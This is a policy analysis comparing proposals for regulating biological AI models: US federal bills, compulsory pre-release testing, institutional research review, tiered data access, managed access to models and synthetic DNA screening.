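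The bill has not become law. In September, Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

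None of these reported changes would lower a threshold or widen the definition of a foundation model. They could still affect small developers by giving states more freedom to go further than Congress and cover them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which may help Trahan, but any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

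### Government review before release

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced with the New York Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, would have the government examine models itself. MeriTalk reports that developers of "covered foundation models" would have to give the NSA access to each model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They could extend the 30-day review once, by 30 days. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline.

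The bill's reach depends on what counts as a covered foundation model. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the bill's target as the most powerful AI models. If "foundation model" has the same meaning as in the FRONTIER Act, a specialised biology model would probably not qualify, even though biological weapons are among the dangers reviewers would look for. A powerful general-purpose agent that could operate such a model for its users would be much more likely to qualify.

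Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026. The bill defines frontier models by capability, as those that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The definition includes models that someone could modify to perform well at such tasks, and systems that combine several models. It has no threshold for compute, revenue or spending, and the model does not have to be general-purpose. A provider would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing the model into interstate or foreign commerce.

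A specialised biology model could therefore qualify, whoever built it. The wording on modification is especially relevant to open models such as Evo, which other scientists trained further on human viruses. It is less clear whether a university that published weights for free would have introduced them into commerce. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the process for deciding which capabilities count. Five officials would choose the board's government members, and none of them runs a health agency, although the Commerce Secretary could appoint outside experts in biology.

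Warner may not have meant to cover small laboratories. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes the bill as mandatory testing for the nation's most advanced models. But a university group reading the bill could not safely assume it was exempt. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, ten times the computing cost of RoseTTAFold.

In a Reuters interview in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner said he wants safety protocols before release because Congress could not wait for an incident before working out how to fix the problem. He said another bipartisan bill focused too much on disclosing incidents afterwards. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that he has since introduced a further bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim.

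### What OpenAI supports

According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for an independent organisation to judge whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill. The company had supported state legislation before, but never a federal mandate for outside assessment.

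On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists his requests, including common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI also backed four California bills, including ones on independent evaluation and screening for biological threats. The governor signed two of the four on 8 September.

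Lehane wrote that the risks "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories". This suggests that a law covering only today's leading companies would become less adequate over time, though it does not commit OpenAI to supporting testing duties for universities.

### Biology models built outside large companies

Critics object that this approach misses biology models that people can build cheaply. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is about 270,000 times what it took to train RoseTTAFold. A university group that built a similar model would also fall below the revenue and spending thresholds, and the model might not count as a foundation model. Testing large companies' chatbots would not measure how much such a model could help a well-equipped team design a more dangerous pathogen.

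Supporters can reply that an unskilled person would most likely use a biology model through a general-purpose agent, and that large developers would still have to test for this. The FRONTIER Act treats harm from such combinations the same way California's law does, so large developers would have the same reason to test their agents with biological tools attached. Some experts can run the tools themselves, but supporters can point to DNA screening and to Sandbrink's caution that many of these risks are speculative. They can add that Congress could widen the law if stronger evidence appeared.

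This reply works well for novices, as long as the agent they use comes from a large developer. It is much weaker for experts, because testing an agent does not show what a skilled team could do with the biology model alone. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also make it hard to widen coverage later, since its official could only raise the thresholds and states might not be able to act first. Supporters could strengthen their position by letting the official also lower the thresholds and by asking a government body to monitor biology models in the meantime.

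### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Large companies may favour regulation that protects their own position. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Auditors and testing teams are a small share of a leading company's budget, but they could slow a challenger that had just crossed a threshold. After the FRONTIER Act's initial one-year period, a newly large developer would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Established companies might also have more influence over the standards, and OpenAI wants leading developers to work together on them.

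Much of this objection does not apply under the tiers, because a challenger that has spent less than $1 billion on AI does not have to write a framework or pay an auditor. The heaviest costs fall on the companies it is trying to catch up with. By the time it crosses the threshold, an audit is unlikely to stop it. A duty on every developer would probably favour incumbents far more, because an evaluation does not cost proportionally less for a small group.

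Exemption could still put small developers at a disadvantage if customers came to treat an official assessment as a mark of safety. OpenAI's blueprint includes a gate for government procurement. If agencies could buy only models that had passed an evaluation, a small developer would have to pay for a test the law did not require or lose the sale. Subsidised testing would reduce this problem. The U.S. Senate bill provides for a subsidised test-bed where companies and independent experts could study models before release, although Warner designed it for security research, not to help small developers compete.

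## The case for binding anyone who builds a dangerous biological model

A law could instead base testing duties on what a model can do, whoever built it. A university's model that could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen would be no safer than a company's model with the same ability. Halstead thinks biological tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a policy of their own. In a detailed 2024 proposal, Bloomfield and colleagues called on national governments to require evaluations of a narrow class of advanced biological models before release. Three of the ten authors had helped build Evo, so the proposal came partly from people who make such models.

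### Why voluntary testing may fall short

Many developers have already promised, in a statement called Responsible AI x Biodesign, to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, run those tests before releasing a model, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The statement has more than 100 signatories, many of them academics who build these models, according to Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025).

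Bloomfield and colleagues welcome these promises but do not think they are enough. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, and developers often lack expertise in biosecurity. The field also has no standard method, so a willing laboratory has to decide which tests to run and what result should stop a release. Pannu and colleagues note that the Biodesign statement did not define the dangerous capabilities that signatories should look for, so two laboratories could run quite different tests and both keep their promise.

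There is some evidence that few developers test their models. A preliminary analysis in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) found that most biological models had openly available weights, and that the vast majority of developers did not explicitly discuss or carry out any biosecurity evaluation or mitigation. But the center gave no figures, and the analysis covered the whole field, so it does not show whether the signatories kept their word. The center also says developers may avoid testing because a bad result could stigmatise their model or create hazardous information.

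The lack of a standard method is a problem for compulsory testing too, because laboratories cannot run a test that nobody has designed. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the government develop tests with outside experts. Until those tests existed, a legal duty to test might produce results almost as uneven as voluntary promises do.

### Which models the proposal would cover

Bloomfield and colleagues would start with two kinds of model. The first is trained on very large amounts of biological data with a lot of compute, and they suggest a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The second uses less compute but is trained on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain, such as new data on what allows viruses to cause pandemics. They think trying to control a much wider range of AI research would probably do more harm than good.

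The compute threshold would have covered very few models at the time. In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described the current frontier for biological models as 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold. At first, the proposal would therefore have worked almost entirely through its rule on sensitive data.

Regulators could change the definition, within limits, as technology developed. They might later need to cover models that run laboratory experiments on their own, even if they were not trained on biological data. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded laboratories, partly because industry is expected to build a growing share of the leading models.

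Bloomfield and colleagues expected the models of 2024 to pose no substantial risk on the tests they had in mind, mainly because good data on how pathogens behave were scarce. But scientists could already produce such data and would probably soon do so faster and more cheaply. They concluded that the ingredients for a highly concerning model might already exist, or soon would. Nobody can take back published weights, so a duty to test that began after the first dangerous release would come too late for that model.

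### Review before release

Under the proposal, a US federal agency would have the power to put a covered model through an independent safety and security evaluation before its release. Evaluators would test whether the model could plausibly help make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or evade immunity and medical treatments. If a direct test would be dangerous, they would use a harmless substitute. The agency would set thresholds in advance so that everyone knew what result would count as a meaningful increase in capability.

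Officials would favour openness by default. If the results were worrying, they could limit access or require the developer to offer the model only through an interface. Bloomfield and colleagues want the agency to have enough money for quick reviews. They also want the rules to account for later changes to a model, as when other scientists trained Evo further on human viruses.

This would be a much stronger check than an audit under the FRONTIER Act, because an independent evaluator would examine the model itself and the government could act on the result. The agency would need staff who understood both biology and machine learning, but the narrow coverage should keep the number of reviews small.

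### Capabilities of concern

Evaluators need to know what to look for. Pannu and colleagues based a list of "capabilities of concern" on existing guidance for laboratory research. A 2024 US policy required a risk assessment for categories of experiment in which an accident or misuse could seriously harm the public. For each category, Pannu and colleagues gave examples of AI capabilities that could do similar work. For instance, an experiment that might make a pathogen spread more easily corresponds to a model that might design such a change.

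The paper presents the list as illustrative. It reports that by 2025 researchers had fully demonstrated only one of the examples, designing virus variants that could evade immunity, and that several others were under active development. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cites further examples that experts considered particularly concerning, including using a pathogen's genetic data to predict how the disease will spread. Public health agencies would also want that ability, so finding it in a model would not by itself justify blocking the model's release.

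Pannu and colleagues chose capabilities over a list of named pathogens. A list gives developers a clear rule and remains useful for controlling access to physical samples. But modern biotechnology can combine parts of different organisms, and a model might suggest something not on any list. A developer who had checked every named pathogen could feel safe without good reason.

Evaluators could not test for everything, so under the proposal they would start with capabilities that might help cause a pandemic in people, or similar outbreaks in animals or plants. Toxins and diseases that do not spread can still kill many people, but the harm ends on its own. Ordinary laboratory safety, by contrast, gives more attention to common accidents with smaller consequences.

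Each capability would then need a test suited to the type of model. An evaluator can question a chatbot, but a genome model does not answer in sentences, so it needs a computational task. The developers of Evo 2, for example, adapted ProteinGym, an existing set of tests of how well models predict the effects of changes to proteins. Evaluators would compare the result with a threshold set beforehand. Crossing it would lead to a specified action, such as restricting access or removing dangerous information from the model.

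The list could direct testing towards the worst risks, but it contains no numerical thresholds, so governments and developers would still have to agree on how much capability was too much. Pannu and colleagues say it would also be very informative to find that most biological models lacked these capabilities.

### What the Johns Hopkins center recommended

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to develop tests for AI models, asked for advice on chemical and biological models in October 2024. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied in December with a broader proposal than that of Bloomfield and colleagues. Several people worked on both proposals, and several of those who wrote the capabilities list also work at the center. Much of the case for this view therefore comes from one group of experts.

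The center recommended scrutiny of a biological model if any one of three conditions applied:

- its developer claimed that it had a capability of concern;
- its training data included highly sensitive biological data; or
- its training used more than 10²³ operations.

Data would count as highly sensitive only if they concerned a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or be modified to do so, and described a dangerous property, such as how it spreads or evades immunity. The center did not want to rely on compute alone because the most dangerous biological models might be small. It also wanted the government to revisit the 10²³ figure regularly.

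When a model met a condition, reviewers could first assess it without running it, then decide whether it needed further evaluation. The center wanted the government or another outside body to provide a shared set of tests so that each laboratory did not have to invent its own.

Developers could base many of these tests on performance measures they already use. ESM3's developers, for example, compared a version of their protein model trained on potentially concerning viral data with one trained without it. Removing the data made the model worse at predicting the effects of changes to viral proteins, without unduly harming its performance on other proteins. The center recommended a similar test for all models that can generate biological sequences or structures, and noted that 217 suitable datasets already existed.

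Because red-teaming could create dangerous knowledge, the center preferred low-risk substitutes and wanted evaluators to keep detailed results private. It also thought the human uplift studies used for chatbots were poorly suited to testing a biological model used on its own, but that evaluators should test how much a chatbot helps people use such a model. In *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*, Hopkins similarly urges policymakers to adapt their approach to the differences between chatbots and biological models.

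Academic groups would get help with the cost. Research grants could include money reserved for outside evaluators, and the government could publish guidance on choosing one. The center also recommended that developers keep a model's weights private if it had a capability of concern, or if someone could readily modify it to have one.

The center admitted that the field was too large and varied for testing before release to work easily as a general strategy. There were hundreds of biological models, perhaps thousands, and routine red-teaming was not feasible. One alternative was to review a project before anyone funded it. The developer would describe the likely benefits and risks, and a committee of biosecurity and AI experts, together with the funder, could require safeguards or refuse approval. This would avoid spending money on a model that nobody should release, but reviewers would have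 to predict what the model could do.

### Extending the EU Act

Hopkins applies similar reasoning to the EU AI Act, which probably leaves most biological models outside its testing duties. She wants the European Commission to issue general guidance that brings the most capable ones into scope. If the Commission decided case by case, it could treat similar models differently, and a model that nobody brought to its attention would go unregulated.

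She also argues that regulators should judge biological models in combination as well as alone. One model might only generate viral genomes, but another could take its output and predict how harmful each virus would be. Together they could have a dangerous capability that neither has alone. This is a good reason to test combinations, though it does not show which developer should pay for the tests when different groups built the models.

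Qureshi and colleagues, who judged that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps in a biological attack, cite other researchers who think a tool must affect the whole chain to add much real-world risk. A simple calculation shows why partial help might still matter. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of completing each step, and a model raises that chance to 40% for four of them:

Without the model: 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.000013, or about 1 in 78,000

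With the model: 0.4⁴ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 4,900

The chance of success is 16 times higher but still small, and it would be zero if any step remained impossible. These figures are invented, and they assume that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the others. The real effect of ESM3 depends on how much it helps at each step.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

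Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced a related bill, S. 5616, in the U.S. Congress on 19 December 2024. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and were accessible to users in the United States. The models also had to be either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

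The bill had no revenue threshold and no exemption for universities. It applied to individuals as well as organisations, and its definition of a developer included anyone who fine-tuned a covered model. Releasing an open-source model counted as deploying it. So someone who modified a covered open model and published the result would probably have had to evaluate it, even if they had used very little compute themselves.

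A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed the evaluation. The developer would have run it before deployment and submitted the results, and the office would have had up to 90 days to review them. If the office found that the developer had not done enough to reduce biological or other listed risks, it could have prohibited deployment, subject to appeal. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Failure to comply with the act could also have led to a fine of up to $1 million a day.

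These were strong powers, but the biology clause would have covered almost no models because of the compute threshold. The largest version of ESM3, trained with about 10²⁴ operations, would have needed 100 times as much compute to qualify. The bill also had no separate rule for sensitive data. The table compares the bill with the other two proposals, using five hypothetical models.

| Model | Bloomfield and colleagues | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | S. 5616 |
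|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Only if trained on very large amounts of biological data | Outside these recommendations, which concern biological models | Covered |
| Genome model, 2 × 10²⁶, public data | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Genome model, 10²⁴, public data | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small biological model, 10²¹, highly sensitive data | Probably covered; the lower compute limit is unspecified | Covered | Not covered |
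| Small biological model, 10²¹, ordinary protein data | Not covered | Only if the developer claims a capability of concern | Not covered |

The bill's method of measuring risk had a related weakness. The office would have compared a model with a "baseline" of what a person could do without access to a *covered* model. That baseline would have included anything smaller biological models made possible, because the bill didn't cover them. As they improved, the baseline would have risen, and a large model might have appeared to add less risk.

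The bill would have required the Commerce Secretary to consider changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, and recommend any to Congress. But the Secretary could not have lowered the threshold without new legislation. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The burden on science

Critics object that compulsory evaluation would slow useful research, but supporters reply that few models would need it. Hopkins argues that the EU's strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful models and that the research exemption would protect academic work. That exemption makes her proposal easier for universities to accept, but it also weakens the principle that duties should depend on a model's capabilities, because building a dangerous model solely for research does not make it safer.

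The reply works best for the compute condition. Pannu and colleagues cite ESM3 and Evo 2 as models that exceeded 10²³ operations, and both came from organisations with far more money than a typical university laboratory. The condition on sensitive data could affect much smaller groups. Many of them would probably already work with dangerous pathogens, or with people who do, and be used to safety reviews.

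The case is less convincing for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's recommendation on model weights. The center expects the vast majority of biological models to be unaffected, but it would restrict any that someone could readily modify to have a dangerous capability. If regulators applied this to every genome model that, like Evo, others could train further, the rule could restrict many models that were harmless when released.

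Even exempt developers would have to check whether they were covered. That would be a small burden if it took only a short questionnaire, but a large one if it required a full evaluation of every model. The proposal therefore depends on finding simple signs of danger that developers can check before testing. How well compute and data work as such signs is disputed.

### The comparison with laboratory research

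Biologists already accept that some work needs approval before it begins. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect people in medical studies or to handle live Ebola virus safely. The US government has also overseen a tiny fraction of life-science research because its results could be misused. Bloomfield and colleagues see evaluating a few advanced models as an extension of this practice.

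The comparison is strongest where the danger comes from information. Experts have spent years judging whether proposed experiments might make a pathogen more dangerous, and Pannu and colleagues note that people have also used the guidance for those judgments to decide what scientists should publish. These experts could help design tests for AI models and interpret the results.

The comparison with live pathogens is weaker when it comes to physical danger. Live Ebola virus can infect someone through a single accident, whereas a model produces predictions or designs that someone would still have to act on in a laboratory. Restricting a model is therefore closer to restricting a publication. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling scientific information poses serious practical and legal difficulties, which is one reason they want narrow rules.

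A model's abilities are also harder to foresee. A committee reviewing an experiment can usually see which organism the scientists will use and what they intend to change. A broad genome model may have thousands of uses, and its developers may not know how well it works for them until after training. Review before development would suit a model with a narrow, stated purpose better than a broad one, which would need another evaluation before release.

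Earlier US reviews of research on enhanced pathogens drew criticism for keeping the risk assessments and the reviewers' names secret, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But publishing AI evaluations in full would be risky, because developers or users might learn how to get around the tests. The center suggests publishing part of the information and giving some outside experts secure access to the rest.

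Finally, much of this oversight applies only to those who need federal funding or a regulator's approval. The US policy on dual-use research applied only to people with federal funding. The Food and Drug Administration can require companies to follow ethical standards in human trials because they need its approval to sell a drug. A privately funded developer who publishes a model's weights online needs neither, so lawmakers would have to create a new legal duty to cover them.

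## The case for relying on research oversight and controls on data and materials

Some model builders and biosecurity specialists think universities and open developers should not have a legal duty to test their models, because other controls suit these groups better. A government or funder could act when a scientist proposes a project, when a laboratory collects sensitive data, when a user asks for a powerful tool or when a customer orders synthetic DNA. All of these controls can work before anyone makes something harmful. Supporters of this view generally accept that a few models need testing, but they object to making tests the main safeguard and to making small laboratories responsible for testing.

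### What protein designers want

Rosetta Commons is a consortium of more than 100 academic and company laboratories that develop software for predicting and designing proteins, including RoseTTAFold and RFdiffusion. In December 2024 some of its members, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), answered the same US government request for advice as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The consortium's director endorsed their reply, *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, but it was not the consortium's official position.

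They argue that it makes little sense to test whether a protein model refuses dangerous requests, as evaluators often do with chatbots. The wording of a request to a chatbot can reveal what the user intends, but a protein model receives a string of amino acids or a set of coordinates, and neither shows why the user wants the answer. A structure predictor that withheld some structures would also be failing at its job. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model, because biological models cannot refuse a request.

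A single testing method could not cover all biological AI models, because even tools from the same community do different jobs. RFdiffusion produces the shape of a protein's backbone, while ProteinMPNN suggests sequences that might fold into a given backbone. Curtis and colleagues knew of only a few groups that had assessed their own models for misuse. These developers had interviewed experts, removed viral data or measured performance on viral proteins. All the assessments seemed to have begun after training, and no developer appeared to have set in advance a result that would require it to act.

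Curtis and colleagues worry more about limits on access than about tests. Some advances have come from scientists who altered the internals of someone else's model. A small academic group might also be unable to maintain access controls permanently, so a rule requiring them could make its model unavailable to everyone.

Some protein designers also distrust the reasons companies give for secrecy. After *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, scientists protested in an open letter, and a Google DeepMind employee then announced that the weights would be released within six months. The episode strengthened a suspicion that companies use safety as a pretext for protecting commercial interests. In a survey of about 50 people, most of whom answered at a conference in Denmark, a majority did not find past safety justifications for limiting access credible. But respondents were divided on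 whether such limits are sometimes justified, and about half had seen at least one paper whose safety or security implications concerned them. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the answers don't suggest that protein designers reject every restriction.

Curtis and colleagues would accept evaluations of the few models most likely to give a pathogen dangerous traits, but they call testing every model "both impractical and unnecessary". They say evaluators should start with a realistic account of who might misuse a model, then compare what it makes possible with what people can already do using other tools. They would rather see laboratories get help at the planning stage. Federal agencies could offer standard toolkits and expert advice to laboratories before they build a model, and funders could favour applicants who used them. If an academic model needs access controls, the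 laboratory should get outside support to run them.

### Voluntary commitments and the EBRC report

Many protein designers had already promised to test their models when they signed the Responsible AI x Biodesign statement, which members of Rosetta Commons and the Institute for Protein Design launched in March 2024. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) lists ten commitments in the statement and 186 signatories by April 2025.

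At a workshop in January 2025 on putting the commitments into practice, several protein designers argued that a design can become a hazard only if someone makes it, and that scientists usually have to make and test many designs to find one that works. Rivera, who wrote the report for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US non-profit, accepts both points. But better models may soon produce more designs that work, leaving less laboratory work. Spotting a threat at the design stage would also be more effective than waiting until it causes harm.

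It is unclear how much testing the commitments have produced. Curtis and colleagues asked survey respondents how they had evaluated biosecurity in their work. Some described checking individual proteins, for instance for toxicity, but none described assessing a model. Many respondents may have used models without building any, so the survey does not show that signatories broke their promise.

Rivera opposes managed access for most current biological tools, mainly because of the burden on developers and users. An academic group would have to pay for servers, build and maintain an interface, and decide which applicants to trust, probably without extra money or staff. Users would find it harder to adapt the model or combine it with other software, and some might waste effort rebuilding it. Researchers have recreated AlphaFold 2 as an open model called OpenFold. It is also hard to say which tools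 justify managed access without a shared account of how someone might misuse them.

But for high-risk models, Rivera would accept requirements much like mandatory testing. Government agencies and outside experts would first define dangerous capabilities and develop ways to measure them. The Commerce Department could then require private developers to report on models that might have these capabilities and submit them for government testing before deployment. Federally funded projects that met the definition would need a plan to reduce the risks, a review before receiving a grant and an evaluation before release. The EBRC report therefore supports exempting most academic models, but not universities as such. Rivera disagrees with supporters of mandatory testing mostly about what should happen before testing becomes mandatory.

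### Expert assessment before testing

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends a cheaper first step. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues advise the UK government to have experts use published research and interviews with specialists to judge the tools' risks, without running the models.

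They doubt that evaluators can currently choose the right models to test. Nobody knows which steps in developing a biological weapon hold attackers back most, and the answer may differ between attackers. A group with few resources might benefit most from a tool that makes a known process cheaper, while a well-funded one might gain more from help with design. Like the Johns Hopkins center, they worry that testing could create dangerous knowledge.

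Experts would first assess many categories of tool. If the existing research gave a clear enough answer about a category, nobody would need to test it. If a category looked dangerous but the research left important questions open, red-teamers could examine models in it. Their findings could be used to build an automated test for later models, and a worrying score could prompt closer red-teaming. Officials and experts would do most of the early work, while developers would mainly need to answer questions.

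This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, especially on a category with plenty of published research. It is less reliable for a new model that can do something earlier models could not. Experts who rely on a paper can judge only what the model's developers chose to measure, and if the developers release the weights on the same day as the paper, the experts' advice may come too late. Assessing whole categories in advance would reduce the delay but would not reveal an unexpected ability in one model.

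### Institutional review of risky research

Research institutions in the United States already review some biology projects for possible misuse. Under the federal policy of May 2024, a scientist with federal funding judged whether a proposed experiment fell into one of the policy's risk categories, and a committee at the scientist's institution checked that judgement. If the experiment was covered, the institution prepared a plan to reduce the risks and sent it to the funding agency.

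The 2024 policy treated computer-only work, which biologists call "in silico" research, more lightly. According to Rivera, it recognised that computer models can be dual-use, but its guidance on reviewing them was voluntary for institutions. A laboratory that trained a model and did no experiments was therefore encouraged but not required to seek a review.

On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It paused federal funding for certain dangerous experiments on pathogens and required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy. The order dealt with laboratory research and created no duty to test AI models. Four months later, Rivera was still urging OSTP to define computer-only pathogen research narrowly and to require review of projects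 that met the definition. Unless a replacement policy does this, a university group that only trains models has no clear federal duty to have them reviewed.

Universities already know how to do institutional review, which is a great advantage. But *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) identifies serious faults in how the US has run it. Under past rules, scientists and committees have had to apply vague standards, such as whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. The National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of basic research, has often overseen work that it also funds. Using the same system for AI models would carry over these problems, as well as its failure to cover privately funded work.

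### Biosecurity Data Levels

A government could also control the data that a dangerous model would need. Computing power and code are widely available, but detailed data on how pathogens behave are expensive and take expertise to produce. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, proposed sorting such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The paper on securing pathogen data, by an overlapping group, suggests how this could work.

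| Level | Type of data | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with usage records and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity and use a physical security key |
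| BDL-3 | Data on spread, severity, immune evasion or resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants in which such traits are stronger than in known natural viruses, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening of users beforehand, and the closest monitoring |

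The controls would apply only to newly created data. Before collecting data, the scientist in charge would choose a level of control, ideally with a simple tool, and a local or regional committee would check the choice by a guaranteed deadline. The scientist could appeal. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind all scientists, including those in private companies.

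For data at the highest levels, researchers would run their code on a secure computer system instead of downloading the data, and could take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. Such systems are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund one that small laboratories could use.

Most of these duties would fall on the people who produce and hold sensitive data, and a protein designer who used ordinary data would have none. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the controls could make open release safer by making it harder to get the data needed to give a published model dangerous abilities.

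Some evidence suggests that the data matter. When researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. But some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone, and many sequences are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses that they would need to revise if models could learn enough from such limited data.

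Leaving existing data alone may still be the best choice. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, thinks trying to withdraw public data would probably be futile and could harm public health. Most of the data that future models will need do not exist yet. But data levels would then do little to stop someone from training a dangerous model on data that are already public.

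Data controls could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from a University of Virginia academic, points out that much early research on the virus might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak. But scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, before anyone knew there would be a pandemic, and vaccine designers were using related data within weeks. An expert panel might not have met in time. The controls could be suspended automatically for any newly discovered human pathogen until the panel decided otherwise, but this would leave the data open when scientists knew least about the danger.

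### Managed access and customer checks

Managed access applies similar tiers to the finished model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI by Carter and Butchello (2026), proposes four risk levels. The conditions for access depend on whether users get the full model, including its weights, or only use it through an interface that the host can monitor.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the interface |
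|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or DNA sequences, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy carriers that evade existing immunity | The same users, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

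A hospital researcher designing AAV carriers could still download a level 3 model, but would have to explain why.

The checks on users become stricter at each level. For "identifiable, legitimate users", a host might check an email address and an institutional affiliation. At the next level, it could ask for identity documents or hold a video call, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. For a specific project, it could check grant documents or contact a colleague. DNA suppliers already make similar checks on their customers and go further for the riskiest orders.

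Checks like these can be unfair to scientists at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in developing countries. Carter and Butchello want hosts to apply the criteria flexibly, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to make the decisions. Another interviewee warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. To reduce the paperwork, Rivera suggests following All of Us, a US health research programme in which institutions take responsibility for their users, who complete training and then need to request access only once.

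Developers of biological models have little experience of checking users for biosecurity purposes. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends that some material be available only to verified scientists. It notes that neighbouring fields verify users by their institution, but that nobody has systematically adopted this practice for AI biosecurity.

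Carter and Butchello agree with Rivera that access controls would be expensive for academics, and they want funders to provide free or cheap hosting and help create shared platforms. Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories could host high-risk models, but Carter and Butchello report a concern that some foreign scientists would struggle to use a platform run by the US government. The proposals differ more on today's models. The NTI framework would bar anonymous downloads of a broad genome model at level 2, while Rivera thinks most current tools do not yet justify managed access.

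The NTI framework is guidance, so it would work only if developers chose to follow it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another post from the University of Virginia, gives reasons to doubt that many academics would. Its author, who serves on promotion committees, writes that they reward publications, open code and open weights. It took years to persuade them to value open-source software, and most would not give similar credit for a release with restricted access. An academic who adopted managed access would take on extra burdens and might harm their career. Many journals and funders also require scientists to share data and tools openly.

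This is a strong objection to a voluntary system, but journals, funders and universities could change these incentives. A journal could accept a model hosted on a managed platform, as long as reviewers and qualified scientists could examine it. Career incentives are also a problem for mandatory testing, since a scientist who expects to be rewarded for releasing a model quickly and openly has a reason to resent any delay.

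### Screening synthetic DNA

Turning a design into a living organism usually requires synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Curtis and colleagues think strengthening this step should be a priority. Stronger screening would protect against designs from any model, including open, foreign and untested ones. Model developers would have no new duties, though their expertise could help improve the screening software.

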